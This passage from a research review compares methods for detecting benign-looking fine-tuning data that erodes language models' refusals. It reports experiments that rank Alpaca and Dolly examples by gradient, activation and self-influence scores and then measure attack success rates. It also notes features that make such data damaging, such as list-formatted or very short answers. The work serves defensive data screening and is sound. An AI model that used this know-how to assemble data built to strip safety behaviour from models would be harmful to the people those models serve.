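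Fine-tuning departs from the other two assumptions, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Batches are easy to handle, because the batch gradient is the average of the examples' gradients. The optimiser is harder to handle, because fine-tuning jobs commonly use Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient by its recent size. This rescaling can reverse the sign of the effect. The small-step argument still holds if the formula uses the update that Adam would make.

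The larger problem is that a detector run before training has only one checkpoint, the starting model. Garima and colleagues' method, TracIn, adds up inner products at several saved checkpoints, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. In the SQSD study, Wang and colleagues followed a Qwen model through fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first its parameters moved quickly in a dangerous direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. An estimate made at the start would have missed the timing and probably the size of that drop.

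### When anyone can detect foreign data

Detection can fail even if safety-eroding data are foreign to the reference set. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when an algorithm that sees only ordinary examples can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable error as its sample grows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of ordinary and foreign distributions in a given collection, which is impossible if the collection contains all possible pairs.

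Overlap between ordinary and foreign data is one obstacle. For example, one kind of text might make up 20% of ordinary data and 50% of foreign data. If 10% of an upload is foreign, passing this text is better, because it misclassifies 5% of the upload while flagging misclassifies 18%. If half the upload is foreign, flagging is better, because it misclassifies 10% while passing misclassifies 25%. The right decision therefore depends on the share of foreign data, which a detector cannot learn from ordinary examples. Fang and colleagues prove that, for neural-network detectors and ordinary data without class labels, a single overlapping pair in the collection rules out the guarantee.

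They show that, without the overlap, suitable neural-network detectors can have the guarantee if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text of limited length technically meets this condition, but a 500-token text drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has more than 10 to the power of 2,000 possible values. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) reaches similar impossibility results in a framework fitted to the usual evaluation metrics.

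Distance can separate ordinary from foreign data when there is a known gap between them. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that non-overlap alone is too weak, since any finite sample fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. But if all foreign data lie more than a known distance τ from all ordinary data, a detector can accept only the examples within τ of a reference example. It then accepts no foreign examples, and it accepts more of the ordinary data as the reference set grows. This is nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 and a threshold of τ.

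Alpaca and the insecure-code data give little reason to expect such a gap, and nobody knows a value of τ. These results show that a detector's good performance on one kind of foreign data does not guarantee good performance on another, though they do not show that every detector will perform badly on a particular dataset.

### Outlier scores depend on the representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a difficulty that remains even with unlimited data. Many detectors treat low probability density as a sign of an outlier. Density measures how tightly probability is packed into a region, so stretching or squeezing the space changes it. For an invertible change of representation f in one dimension,

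p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the outlier. Recording x⁴ instead of x loses no information, but the densities at the same two points become about 0.62 and 50, so 0.9 looks like the outlier. If the data were recorded as x², the density would be 1 everywhere and no value would look like an outlier.

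Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible transformation can produce almost any ranking of points by density. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. This applies to Mahalanobis distance, which ranks points by density if the vectors are Gaussian, so confirming that they are Gaussian would not show that the right examples get high scores. Linear changes of coordinates leave Mahalanobis distance unchanged if the detector recomputes the mean and covariance, but different layers and embedding models are related in nonlinear ways.

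Dividing by a second density solves the problem because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both densities and cancels. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses this idea by subtracting a background score. However, someone must choose the background distribution, which amounts to guessing what the anomalies look like.

The theorems apply to continuous data with positive density everywhere. Activations are continuous vectors, but they come from discrete texts, and relabelling alone does not change the probabilities of discrete texts. The exact argument therefore does not apply to perplexity, although Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of tokens or language introduces a similar arbitrariness. The theorems establish that bad rankings are possible, but how often real activations produce them is an empirical question.

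### Curvature and delayed damage

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine why training on unrelated data often harms a model's safety behaviour. This is puzzling because safety behaviour seems to depend on relatively few directions among billions of parameters, and a random update would have almost no component in those directions.

They assume that the starting model is already optimal for safety. The safety gradient is then zero, and the first-order formula predicts no effect from any example. The damage from a parameter change Δθ comes from the next term in the approximation:

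damage ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond to movement in each direction. This damage cannot be negative. If the probabilities respond only to the first coordinate, with strength 1, then (−2, 1) and (2, 1) both cause damage of 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.1, and (0, √5) still causes none. An unsigned score therefore makes more sense for a model at a safety optimum, as long as it measures movement in the sensitive directions rather than overall size.

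Their account has three conditions. Safety is sensitive to parameter changes mainly in a few directions, the initial fine-tuning gradient has only a small component in those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. In a small example, the parameters are x, which affects safety, and y, which does not, and the fine-tuning loss is y + xy. Starting from (0, 0), one gradient descent step with η = 0.1 leads to (0, −0.1), leaving x unchanged. The gradient now has an x component, so the next step leads to (0.01, −0.2), and after ten steps x is about 0.47. A gradient score computed at the start would not have flagged this data, because the x component was zero there.

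In the general case, movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time t. Damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. The published proof does not quite establish this fourth-power law, because it subtracts an error term of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ early in training, when the law is supposed to apply. The experiments do not test the law or measure the curvature condition.

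The zero-gradient assumption is also doubtful. Bianchi and colleagues made a model safer with a few hundred extra demonstrations, which would have been impossible at a safety optimum. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it requires that no small parameter change improve safety to first order, which also implies a zero gradient. A real safety-trained model probably has a small, nonzero gradient, in which case both the signed first-order effect and the curvature effect matter.

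### The overlap score and its check on seven datasets

Springer and colleagues turn the damage formula into an overlap score. For each weight matrix, they take the change ΔW that fine-tuning produced, compress it to 4,096 numbers with a random projection P, and compute

OS = (P vec(ΔW))ᵀ F (P vec(ΔW))

where vec lists the matrix entries as one vector. They estimate F from the model's gradients on 100 safe answers. A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights in directions to which those answers are sensitive.

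The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices. A Gemini model then rated the harmfulness of the two models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
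|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
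| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, bad advice and openly harmful data had clearly higher overlap scores than the benign datasets. The selected Alpaca examples did not, although they did about as much damage as the bad advice. A detector would be most useful for harmful data that looks benign, like these examples. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the projection or the variety of Alpaca may explain why the examples did not score higher. They group school mathematics with the low-overlap benign data, but it left the Qwen model almost as harmful as the selected Alpaca examples did. With LoRA, they found no clear relation between overlap and harmfulness.

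The score is presented as a way to assess risk before deployment, and it could reduce the need for some safety testing. But computing it requires ΔW, so someone has to train the model first. Replacing ΔW with the gradient of an example the model has not been trained on would give a score before training, but would ignore the bending that motivates the theory.

### The best case for distance

Guan and colleagues give an intuitive argument for looking at outliers. Safety training teaches a model to behave well within a certain scope, and fine-tuning on data outside that scope may push the parameters into regions where nobody has checked its behaviour.

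One way to relate distance to the effect of training is to assume that similar examples have similar effects. Suppose one training step on a reference example raises the safety loss by 0.01, and this effect changes by at most 0.05 per unit of distance. A step on a new example 0.2 units away can then raise the loss by at most 0.02, while a step on one 10 units away could change it by anything from −0.49 to +0.51. Under this assumption, distance measures uncertainty about an example's effect. That would justify testing distant data more carefully, but not assuming that it is harmful.

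The argument requires a reference set that is harmless to train on, and the Alpaca results show that ordinary-looking data may not be. It also requires that examples close together in the chosen representation have similar effects when used for training. For the insecure-code data, an embedding of the code alone could not ensure this.

A more basic objection is that, in the first-order theory, training on one text affects the answer to another in proportion to their similarity. Data whose activations have almost nothing in common with those for harmful requests should therefore barely affect refusals, and the examples with the largest effects, whether helpful or harmful, should lie close to the safety data. Unrelated data can also do damage through curvature, but the theory of Springer and colleagues does not imply that the damage increases with distance.

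## Experiments that train on examples ranked by score

The theory leaves open whether the most damaging examples lie close to harmful data, far from ordinary data, or in neither place. Several research groups have tested scores through fine-tuning experiments. They score every example in a benign-looking dataset, such as Alpaca or Dolly, and sort the examples by score. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each of several equal-sized slices of the sorted list, using the same training settings, and measure how often each copy answers harmful requests. Any difference between copies should therefore come from the examples or from chance.

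Many of these experiments compare training on the highest-scoring examples with training on a random sample. This can show that a score finds damaging examples, but not that low-scoring examples are safe. Suppose the attack success rate is 50% after training on the top-scoring slice, 15% after a random slice and 50% after the bottom slice. Comparing only the top and random slices would miss the damage from the bottom slice, and a provider who deleted only the top slice would leave equally damaging data behind. Such results do occur, so experiments that also train on low-scoring or middle-scoring examples provide stronger evidence.

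### Closeness to harmful examples

He and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-7b-Chat. They used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. Their reference set was ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer. One of their methods, representation matching, picks the benign examples whose activations have the highest cosine similarity to those of each harmful example. The other, gradient matching, scales the gradient from the first ten tokens of the answer to length 1. An example scores high if its gradient is more similar to the average gradient of the harmful answers than to that of refusals to the same requests. The first-order formula for one training step motivates this score.

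They trained on the 100 top-ranked examples for five epochs, repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the resulting models on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the mean attack success rate, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 examples closest by activations | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
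| 100 top examples by gradient | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Whole dataset, 1 epoch | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Examples selected by either score did far more damage than random ones. On Alpaca, the selected examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones. On Dolly, the activation score was weaker, and the 100 examples it selected did less damage than training once on the whole dataset. Runs on the gradient-selected Dolly examples varied so much that a single run could easily have given 35% or 70%.

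Training on the 100 lowest-scoring examples is a harder test. With the gradient score, these examples gave 3.8% on Alpaca, compared with 66.5% for the top examples. On Dolly they gave 17.5%, well below the top examples but no better than a random selection.

The ranking failed when He and colleagues left out the refusals and scored examples only by similarity to the harmful gradients. On Alpaca, training on the top examples gave 46.6% and training on the bottom ones gave 53.1%. On Dolly the order was reversed, with 4.9% for the top and 47.9% for the bottom. These results are hard to reconcile with the first-order theory, in which alignment with a harmful gradient should by itself predict damage. He and colleagues suspect confounding factors but do not identify them. A plausible explanation is that the gradients of a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request have a large part in common,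 and subtracting one from the other removes it.

Ranking by activations alone failed in a similar way on GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset. The top 100 examples gave 18.3% and the bottom 100 gave 47.3%, while random examples gave 41.0%. The gradient score ranked the two groups in the right order, with 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100. The model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 18.4% before training to 21.0% with the top examples and 19.2% with the bottom ones.

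Much of what the scores picked up was format. The top Alpaca examples by activations were all lists or bullet points, and 45 of the top 100 by gradient were requests for a list. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start, the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is unusually good causal evidence because the questions and most of the wording stayed the same. Outside embeddings may miss such changes, since adding "1." to an answer would presumably hardly move a vector that represents its meaning.

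The selected examples also had a larger effect than random ones on other models. The 100 Alpaca examples chosen using Llama-2-7b-Chat's activations gave 57.0% on Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% for random examples. On Gemma-7B, the figures were 49.3% and 34.2%. Reddy and colleagues later applied gradient ranking to almost a million examples to remove the riskiest.

### Outliers by self-influence

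Guan and colleagues used no reference set. They treated damaging examples as outliers and ranked examples by self-influence, the squared length of an example's gradient. This resembles OOD detection, but self-influence measures distance from zero in gradient space rather than from a collection of ordinary examples.

Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 Dolly examples with the highest length-corrected self-influence scores raised its average harmfulness score on HEx-PHI from 1.18 to 3.71 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for random examples. The top 100 Alpaca examples gave 3.47, compared with 1.13 for random ones. Examples selected with the gradient score of He and colleagues gave 3.40 on Dolly and 3.52 on Alpaca. Training was repeated three times for each dataset, with standard deviations of up to 0.26, so the two methods are about equally good at finding damaging examples. Self-influence does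 this without any harmful examples for comparison.

Harmfulness peaked when Guan and colleagues trained on the top 50 to 100 examples and declined as they added lower-ranked ones. They suggest that the lower-ranked examples contain more content unrelated to harm. A score can therefore work very well for the first 100 examples but be much less informative for the first 1,000.

Two sets of examples that do equal damage at first can differ in how long the damage lasts. After the first round of training, Guan and colleagues trained the models again on 2,000 clinical questions. At the lowest learning rate they tried, harmfulness afterwards was 3.39 for models first trained on examples chosen by self-influence, 2.13 for those first trained on He and colleagues' selection, and 1.31 without the first round. Mixing the selected examples into 2,000 Dolly examples, at a share of only 1%, also made the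 model more harmful than random data did. This matters for detection because real uploads would contain such examples among many others.

These experiments test only the top-ranked examples. They show that some examples with large gradients are damaging, but they do not rule out that examples with small gradients are damaging too.

### Answer length

Plain self-influence mostly picks out very short answers, and models trained on them become terse. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, one of Guan and colleagues' models answered only "Cocaine." Models trained on the top Dolly examples also became less useful in general, scoring 1.58 on a standard test of helpfulness, compared with 5.40 for the original model.

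Short answers can erode refusals, possibly because they concentrate training on the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tracked Llama-2-7B-Chat through training on 100 harmful examples and found that its predictions changed most for the first few tokens of the answer. When an answer is only three tokens long, all of the training loss comes from those tokens.

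To correct the bias, Guan and colleagues added a term for length:

Self-Inf-N(z) = log(Self-Inf(z) + 1) + log(T + 1)

T is the number of tokens in the answer. Apart from the added 1s, this ranks examples by self-influence multiplied by length. Self-influence tends to fall as answers get longer, and multiplying by length offsets this. Examples selected with the corrected score did more damage and left the model more useful, with a helpfulness score of 3.48 on Dolly.

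Wang and colleagues, who developed SQSD, examined the loss at each token to find the source of the bias. The first token of an answer is hard to predict because many openings are possible. In a very short answer, the marker that ends it is also hard to predict, because the model predicts that the answer will continue. These two high losses raise the average more in a short answer because it has few other tokens. In Dolly, the average loss per answer ranged from 2 to 12 for the shortest answers (four to nine tokens) and was mostly between 1 and 4 for medium and long answers.

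Yet short answers did little damage in their own test. They sorted Dolly purely by answer length and trained Qwen3-8B separately on five bands of 1,000 examples. Training on the band with the shortest answers, which averaged three tokens, produced the lowest attack success rate, 1.82%. Guan and colleagues, however, had found that 100 answers of fewer than four tokens made Llama-2 exceptionally harmful. The two experiments used different models, amounts of data and judges. The difference in judges may explain much of the disagreement, because it is debatable whether a one-word answer to a harmful request is harmful.

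The result counts against using perplexity as a detector, because it would tend to rank these short, high-loss answers as the most suspicious in the dataset.

### Comparing answers with compliance and refusal

Other methods look for damaging examples with activations from a carefully chosen layer. Li and colleagues call their method LARF, for layer-aware representation filtering. To choose the layer, they strengthen or weaken each layer's parameters by 10% or 20% and count how many harmless but alarming-looking requests the model then refuses. They use the layer where this changes the count most, which was the 13th in two Llama-3 models and the 18th in Qwen2.5-7B. An example's score is

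s(z) = cos(h, h_unsafe) − cos(h, h_safe)

where h is the example's activation vector at the end of its answer, h_unsafe is the average for harmful answers to a set of requests and h_safe is the average for refusals to the same requests.

Li and colleagues trained three models on the 1,000 top-ranked examples and tested them on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests that fine-tuned models are especially likely to answer. For Alpaca, the attack success rates were 44.5% to 52.0%, compared with 22.5% to 27.5% for random examples. For Dolly, they were 79.3% to 84.0%, compared with 50.5% to 55.3%. As with gradients, the ranking worked less well without the comparison with refusals. When Li and colleagues scored Alpaca only by similarity to harmful answers, the top examples damaged Llama-3's safety less and the bottom examples damaged it more.

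Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from a different account of what goes wrong. They compared activations before and after benign fine-tuning and concluded that the model still recognised harmful requests but had become more compliant in general. They therefore look for training answers that push the model towards compliance. Using 100 harmful requests, they subtract the average activations for refusals from the average activations for harmful answers, which gives a compliance direction v. The score of an example is

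CSS(z) = (h_target − h_own) · v

Here h_target is the average activation vector for the training answer, and h_own is the average for the answer the original model would have given. To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace h_own with the activations at the end of the prompt, so the model does not have to write an answer. The score is signed, so an answer far from the model's own gets a high score only if it lies in the direction of compliance.

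They trained two Llama-3 models and Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The table averages their DirectHarm4 results over the three models and two datasets. Llama Guard is a classifier that judges whether text is harmful. GradSafe compares gradients using the request and the word "Sure" in place of the training answer.

| Score | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Gap |
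|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 69.3% | 3.0% | 66.3 |
| LARF | 62.4% | 5.9% | 56.5 |
| Two-sided gradients (He and colleagues) | 57.4% | 30.0% | 27.5 |
| Llama Guard | 55.3% | 39.7% | 15.6 |
| GradSafe | 44.1% | 44.9% | −0.8 |

Random examples averaged 29.1% and the original models 11.1%. Every method in the table picked top examples that did more damage than random ones, but the methods differed in their bottom examples. GradSafe's were as damaging as its top ones, and Llama Guard's were more damaging than random data. Li and colleagues describe LARF as the most effective method for all their models, but in their earlier results GradSafe's top Dolly examples did more damage to Llama-3 on two of the three sets of harmful requests. Without the bottom examples, GradSafe could look like the better detector there.

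Models trained on the examples scored lowest by DataShield and LARF refused more often than the original models. These examples may strengthen safety behaviour. They may also teach the model to give short answers, which may contain less text that a classifier would label harmful. Zhang and colleagues found that low-scoring Dolly examples had much shorter answers and were mostly classification, extraction or questions about a supplied passage, whereas brainstorming and open questions were common among the high-scoring examples. LARF's 1,000 top-scoring Alpaca examples also had long answers, averaging 333 to 354 tokens depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset.

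Both methods are much faster than using gradients. For 10,000 Alpaca examples, Zhang and colleagues report ten minutes for LARF, half an hour for DataShield and three and a half hours for two-sided gradients.

The two studies got very different results even on random data. Both trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 random Dolly examples, averaged the results over three draws and used Llama Guard to judge the answers to DirectHarm4. Li and colleagues got 54.0% and Zhang and colleagues got 21.5%, so results from different papers can differ by over 30 points even with the same judge and control. Zhang and colleagues also list figures for SEAL, which trains a separate ranking model. These figures are nearly identical for the top and bottom examples, and most match those Li and colleagues had published, so they are not a reliable new comparison.

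### Five bands across the whole ranking

Wang and colleagues tested whole rankings rather than only their ends. They used 5,000 examples by default from each of Dolly and Alpaca, divided each ranking into five bands of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each band. Seven rankings, two datasets, three models and five bands gave 210 fine-tuned models. If a score is useful, the attack success rate should fall from each band to the next.

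Their own score, SQSD, is

SQSD(z) = Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

For each weight matrix m, uₘ is the change that one training step on z would cause, scaled to length 1. The danger direction dₘ is the direction the matrix moved when Wang and colleagues trained a model on 3,000 harmful examples. The safety direction sₘ is the direction it moved when they trained a model to prefer safer answers. The score has two versions because they took the harmful examples from two datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. They scale each change to length 1 to correct for length bias. Without this scaling, the top band's answers averaged only 12 tokens, and the difference between the top and bottom bands for one model fell from 68.7 points to 12.5.

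The comparison methods were LARF, Self-Inf-N, the two methods from He and colleagues, and a reward model (a separate model that rates how unsafe a text is). The next table shows the attack success rates for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, one of the six combinations.

| Ranking | Band 1 (top) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
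| SQSD (Aegis) | 45% | 28% | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| LARF | 84% | 71% | 13% | 19% | 1% |
| Reward model | 60% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Self-Inf-N | 48% | 35% | 7% | 36% | 21% |
| Two-sided gradients | 3% | 29% | 39% | 22% | 16% |
| Activation similarity | 10% | 16% | 52% | 28% | 26% |

SQSD produced the right order here, and LARF nearly did. The difference between the top and bottom of the ranking was larger for LARF than for either version of SQSD. Activation similarity placed the most damaging examples in the middle band, and filtering out the top fifth of its ranking would have removed the least damaging data.

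The table below shows the attack success rate for the top band minus the rate for the bottom band, in percentage points, averaged over all six combinations. Wang and colleagues report these rates on three sets of harmful requests, of which CategoricalHarmfulQA is their main one. The last column counts the combinations in which the rate on that set never rose from one band to the next.

| Ranking | CategoricalHarmfulQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | Correct order |
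|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD (BeaverTails) | 55.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 5 of 6 |
| SQSD (Aegis) | 44.5 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward model | 43.8 | 53.5 | 47.6 | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | 33.8 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 0 of 6 |
| Two-sided gradients | 6.7 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 1 of 6 |
| Self-Inf-N | 6.5 | −8.4 | −3.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Activation similarity | 0.6 | −4.7 | −0.5 | 0 of 6 |

Five results in random order would fall in the right order only once in 120 times, so SQSD's ten successes out of twelve are not due to chance. The count is a strict test for the other methods, however, because a single reversal between neighbouring bands counts as a failure. LARF's mean difference was 51.2 points on Qwen3 and Llama-3.1, but it did badly because its ranking was useless on Llama-2, where the mean difference was −1.0.

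### Why strong methods did badly on five bands

Self-Inf-N and the gradient score of He and colleagues had both seemed excellent at picking 100 damaging examples. Part of the explanation is that a band is a far less extreme selection. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples after filtering, so the top 100 are the top 0.2%. A random sample of 5,000 would contain about ten of those 100, which would make up 1% of the top band. A score can identify a few very damaging examples and still be uninformative about the other 99%, which a provider screening a whole dataset also needs to assess.

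Some rankings also have damaging examples at both ends. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1 on Alpaca examples ranked by Self-Inf-N gave AdvBench rates of 86.9%, 14.6%, 14.6%, 63.7% and 81.2% for the five bands, from top to bottom. Comparing the top band with only the second or third would have made the score look very effective.

The amount of training also differs. He and colleagues trained on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five epochs, for a total of 25 parameter updates. Wang and colleagues used batches of eight for ten epochs, for a total of 1,250 updates per band. A gradient from the starting model predicts the effect of 25 updates much better than the effect of 1,250.

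The rival methods also differed from their original versions. Wang and colleagues do not mention restricting two-sided gradients to the first ten tokens, which He and colleagues had found more informative. Wang and colleagues' version of LARF uses inner products where Li and colleagues used cosine similarity, so vector length affects the ranking. They also searched for LARF's layer only from the 11th upwards, and chose the 11th for Llama-2. The best layer for that model may be lower, which could explain why LARF failed on it.

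The number of runs is small for such noisy measurements. Wang and colleagues give a single figure for each band, with no measure of spread, whereas Fraser and colleagues repeated every fine-tuning run with five seeds. If a single run has a standard deviation of 10 points, within the range He and colleagues found, the standard deviation is about 14 points for the difference between two bands and about 6 for the average of six such differences. On that assumption, the table does not show a reliable difference among the three weakest methods, and the difference between LARF and the reward model is also uncertain. The gap between the weak and strong groups is too large to be noise.

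### How far to trust SQSD

Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues each compared their own method with competing ones, and each found that theirs performed best overall. This is normal in machine learning, but researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than the competing ones. Nobody has yet compared SQSD with DataShield.

Wang and colleagues computed the danger part of the SQSD score on a fine-tuned checkpoint rather than on the original model. They fine-tuned the model on Dolly or Alpaca, saved checkpoints and chose one at which safety was changing quickly. For Qwen3 this was step 5,850 of about 6,250. They normally took the most sensitive checkpoint, but sometimes took the one ranked third or fourth when the first choice's scores did not consistently predict the damage. In those cases they chose the checkpoint partly by looking at the results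 its scores were supposed to predict, which makes the results look better than a provider could expect.

In four of the six combinations, the checkpoint came from training on the same dataset that SQSD then ranked, so those results don't show detection before training. In the other two, Alpaca with Qwen3 and Alpaca with Llama-2, the checkpoint came from training on Dolly. SQSD still worked in these two, but its lead over the reward model was small. The mean difference between the top and bottom bands on CategoricalHarmfulQA was about 39 points for both versions of SQSD and 31 for the reward model.

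Its scores carry over to other models. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B put the Dolly bands in the correct order for the larger Qwen3 versions. The top and bottom bands gave 55.1% and 7.1% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and 28.9% and 2.0% for the 32-billion-parameter version. The scores also worked for Llama-3.1, although even the bottom band gave 28.0%. A provider could therefore compute the scores with a small model and use them for a large one.

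Perhaps the most surprising result is that the reward model, which scores the text without access to the model that will be fine-tuned, did about as well on average as one version of SQSD on the main set of requests. This suggests that "benign" datasets contain a fair amount of mildly bad content. One of the high-risk Dolly examples that Zhang and colleagues print explains how to fake a fever to skip school. Llama Guard's top Dolly examples were also very damaging in their tests, with rates of over 80% for two of the three models. A text classifier may be able to detect some of the examples that researchers describe as hidden dangers if its score is used to rank examples, not just to flag them.

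### Rankings by plain distance

Most of the successful scores above are signed comparisons between compliance and refusal. There is less evidence on plain distance, but the five-band experiment provides some. Wang and colleagues' version of representation matching scores each example by its greatest cosine similarity to any of ten harmful examples. For vectors of length 1, this is equivalent to nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1 and a harmful reference set, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The score's mean difference on their main test was 0.6 points. A larger and more varied reference set might do better, since the ten examples all came from one of He and colleagues' files.

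In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) ran a larger test on models that take speech as input. They ranked harmless spoken questions by cosine distance to the nearest harmful spoken request, using time-averaged vectors from each model's own audio encoder, the component that turns sound into numbers. They then trained three models on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the recordings, or on random selections of the same size.

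| Model | Share of data | Closest recordings | Random recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 25% | 58.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 50% | 30.0% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-Audio | 75% | 34.6% | 32.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25% | 14.8% | 13.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 50% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 75% | 19.2% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25% | 30.1% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 50% | 37.7% | 12.3% |
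| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75% | 8.6% | 11.0% |

These are attack success rates on AdvBench. Nearness to harmful speech predicted damage well for two of the models at the smaller selection sizes, but hardly at all for Audio Flamingo 3. On a second set of harmful requests, training on the closest recordings did more damage than training on random ones in only three of nine comparisons. Differences should shrink at 75%, because any two selections of that size share at least two-thirds of their recordings. But Kimi-Audio's result with random recordings rises from 2.9% to 32.7% between the two larger sizes, which suggests that single runs are as unreliable here as they are for text.

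The choice of encoder also changed the outcome. When Roh and colleagues ranked the recordings by the meaning of their transcripts, training on the closest quarter raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 87.1%. Training on the closest quarter by sound lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate from 7.7% to 2.9%. Which examples count as close to harmful therefore depends on the encoder, and an encoder that works for one model can fail for another.

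No published study appears to have ranked fine-tuning examples by Mahalanobis distance, or by plain distance from ordinary, safe examples, and then trained a model on the ranked examples. OOD detectors normally measure distance from such ordinary examples, but the experiments with nearest-neighbour distance all measure closeness to harmful data, and self-influence uses no reference set.

Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does much less damage, which is the best indirect support for scoring examples by distance from ordinary data. With Dolly questions, one epoch of such training even made the model slightly safer, though longer training left it a little less safe than it was at the start. But the experiment compared whole datasets, one familiar to the model and one not. It does not show that the examples furthest from the model's usual answers do the most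 damage within a single dataset, and the harmless three-token answers in Dolly are a reason to doubt that they do.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A researcher could fit a mean and covariance matrix to a safety-trained model's activations on ordinary instruction data, then rank the examples in Alpaca and Dolly separately by Mahalanobis distance. Splitting each ranking into five bands and training on each band with five seeds would take 50 runs per model. Matching the bands for answer length and list format would show whether distance helps predict the loss of safety behaviour beyond what those two features predict.

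## Experiments that remove flagged examples before training

A provider would normally use a detector to delete suspicious examples and train on the rest. Several research groups have tested this by filtering a dataset, fine-tuning a model on what remains, and measuring how often the model gives harmful answers and how well it does its task. Most of them first mix known harmful examples into ordinary data, so they know which examples the filter should find.

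Deleting data can make a model safer even when the filter is useless, because a smaller dataset usually means fewer parameter updates and less change to the model. A good experiment therefore includes a control run with the same number of examples deleted at random.

### SAFT: distance along the main direction of variation

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, tested an early filter called SAFT. It takes one activation vector z per example, finds the mean μ of the whole upload and the direction v along which the vectors vary most, and computes

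s(z) = ((z − μ) · v)²

SAFT computes both the mean and the direction from the uploaded data, so it uses no separate reference set. It assumes that harmful examples lie far from the mean and account for much of the variation.

SAFT weights directions in nearly the opposite way to Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier worked example, the reference points varied mostly horizontally, so v is horizontal. SAFT scores (3, 0) as 9 and (0, 1.5) as 0, although (0, 1.5) has the greater Mahalanobis distance.

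Choi and colleagues built datasets of 3,000 question-answer pairs, of which 10% to 30% were harmful. They used 100 labelled examples to set the threshold. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful share of data | No filter | Random removal | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 27.6% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 37.6% | 29.1% |
| 30% | 40.9% | 37.5% | 29.6% |

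The models' answers to harmless questions stayed about as close to the reference answers as before. SAFT is also fast, taking seven seconds to select from 5,000 examples in a later comparison.

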